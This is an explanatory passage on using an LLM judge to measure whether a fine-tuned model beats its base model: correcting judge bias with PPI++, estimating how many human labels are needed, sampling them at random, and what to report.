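An LLM judge can easily compare thousands of replies, but more comparisons don't remove its bias. Suppose people prefer each model half the time. If the judge agrees with them 90% of the time when they prefer the tuned model and 80% of the time when they prefer the base model, the tuned model's raw win rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. That looks like the 5-point gain the shop hoped to detect, and more verdicts would make it look more certain.

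The number of human labels is therefore the real limit. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for PPI++ when the judge scores many more replies than people do:

human labels needed ≈ labels needed without a judge × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If both models win about half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ equals J. The table uses the exact formula for a 5-point change and assumes the judge also scores 5,000 messages that nobody labels.

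| Judge's agreement with people | J | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 | 784 |
| 68% | 0.37 | 0.13 | about 690 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.49 | about 430 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.81 | about 170 |

The second row is realistic for open-ended chat. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. At that rate of agreement, 5,000 judge verdicts replace only about 90 human ones. For a clearer question, such as whether a reply states the right refund, the judge could save the shop most of the work.

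The shop can also start from the number of labels it can collect. With 200 labels and a J of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is at least ±4.9 points, however many messages the judge scores. With the 30 labels per model that Arawjo recommends as a minimum, it is about ±13 points. Thirty labels may be enough for the statistical method to be valid, but they are too few to determine whether an adapter is 5 points better.

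The shop should choose the replies to label at random before anyone sees the results. Labelling only the cases where the judge seems unsure, or adding labels until the result becomes significant, breaks the assumptions behind the usual formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, though newer versions relax this assumption. Labels that the shop used to improve the judge's prompt can't be part of the calibration set.

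### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting results from an LLM judge. Combined and adapted to fine-tuning, they come to the following:

- what the score measures, such as a win rate or a pass rate, and how it counts ties
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and any part that it or a related model played in training
- the raw score as well as the corrected one, and the method of correction
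- how many replies people labelled for each model, how the shop chose them, and how well the people agreed with each other
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and ΔJ if the report compares the models' separate scores
- the confidence interval for the result, and whether it covers the choice of messages, the human labels and repeated judge runs
- the number of training seeds, and how many adapters the shop tried before choosing this one

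The shop could report its main result like this: "The tuned model won 58% of comparisons with the base model (95% interval 54% to 62%), after PPI++ correction with 400 randomly chosen human labels. The judge's uncorrected win rate for the tuned model on 2,000 other messages was 61%. The judge's sensitivity was 0.9 and its specificity was 0.8. The interval covers one adapter and doesn't include variation between training runs."

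If J is low, the report should make a weaker claim. Fiedler warns against trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable result. In the biology test, the choice of correction could have changed the result from a 33-point deficit to a 15-point lead.
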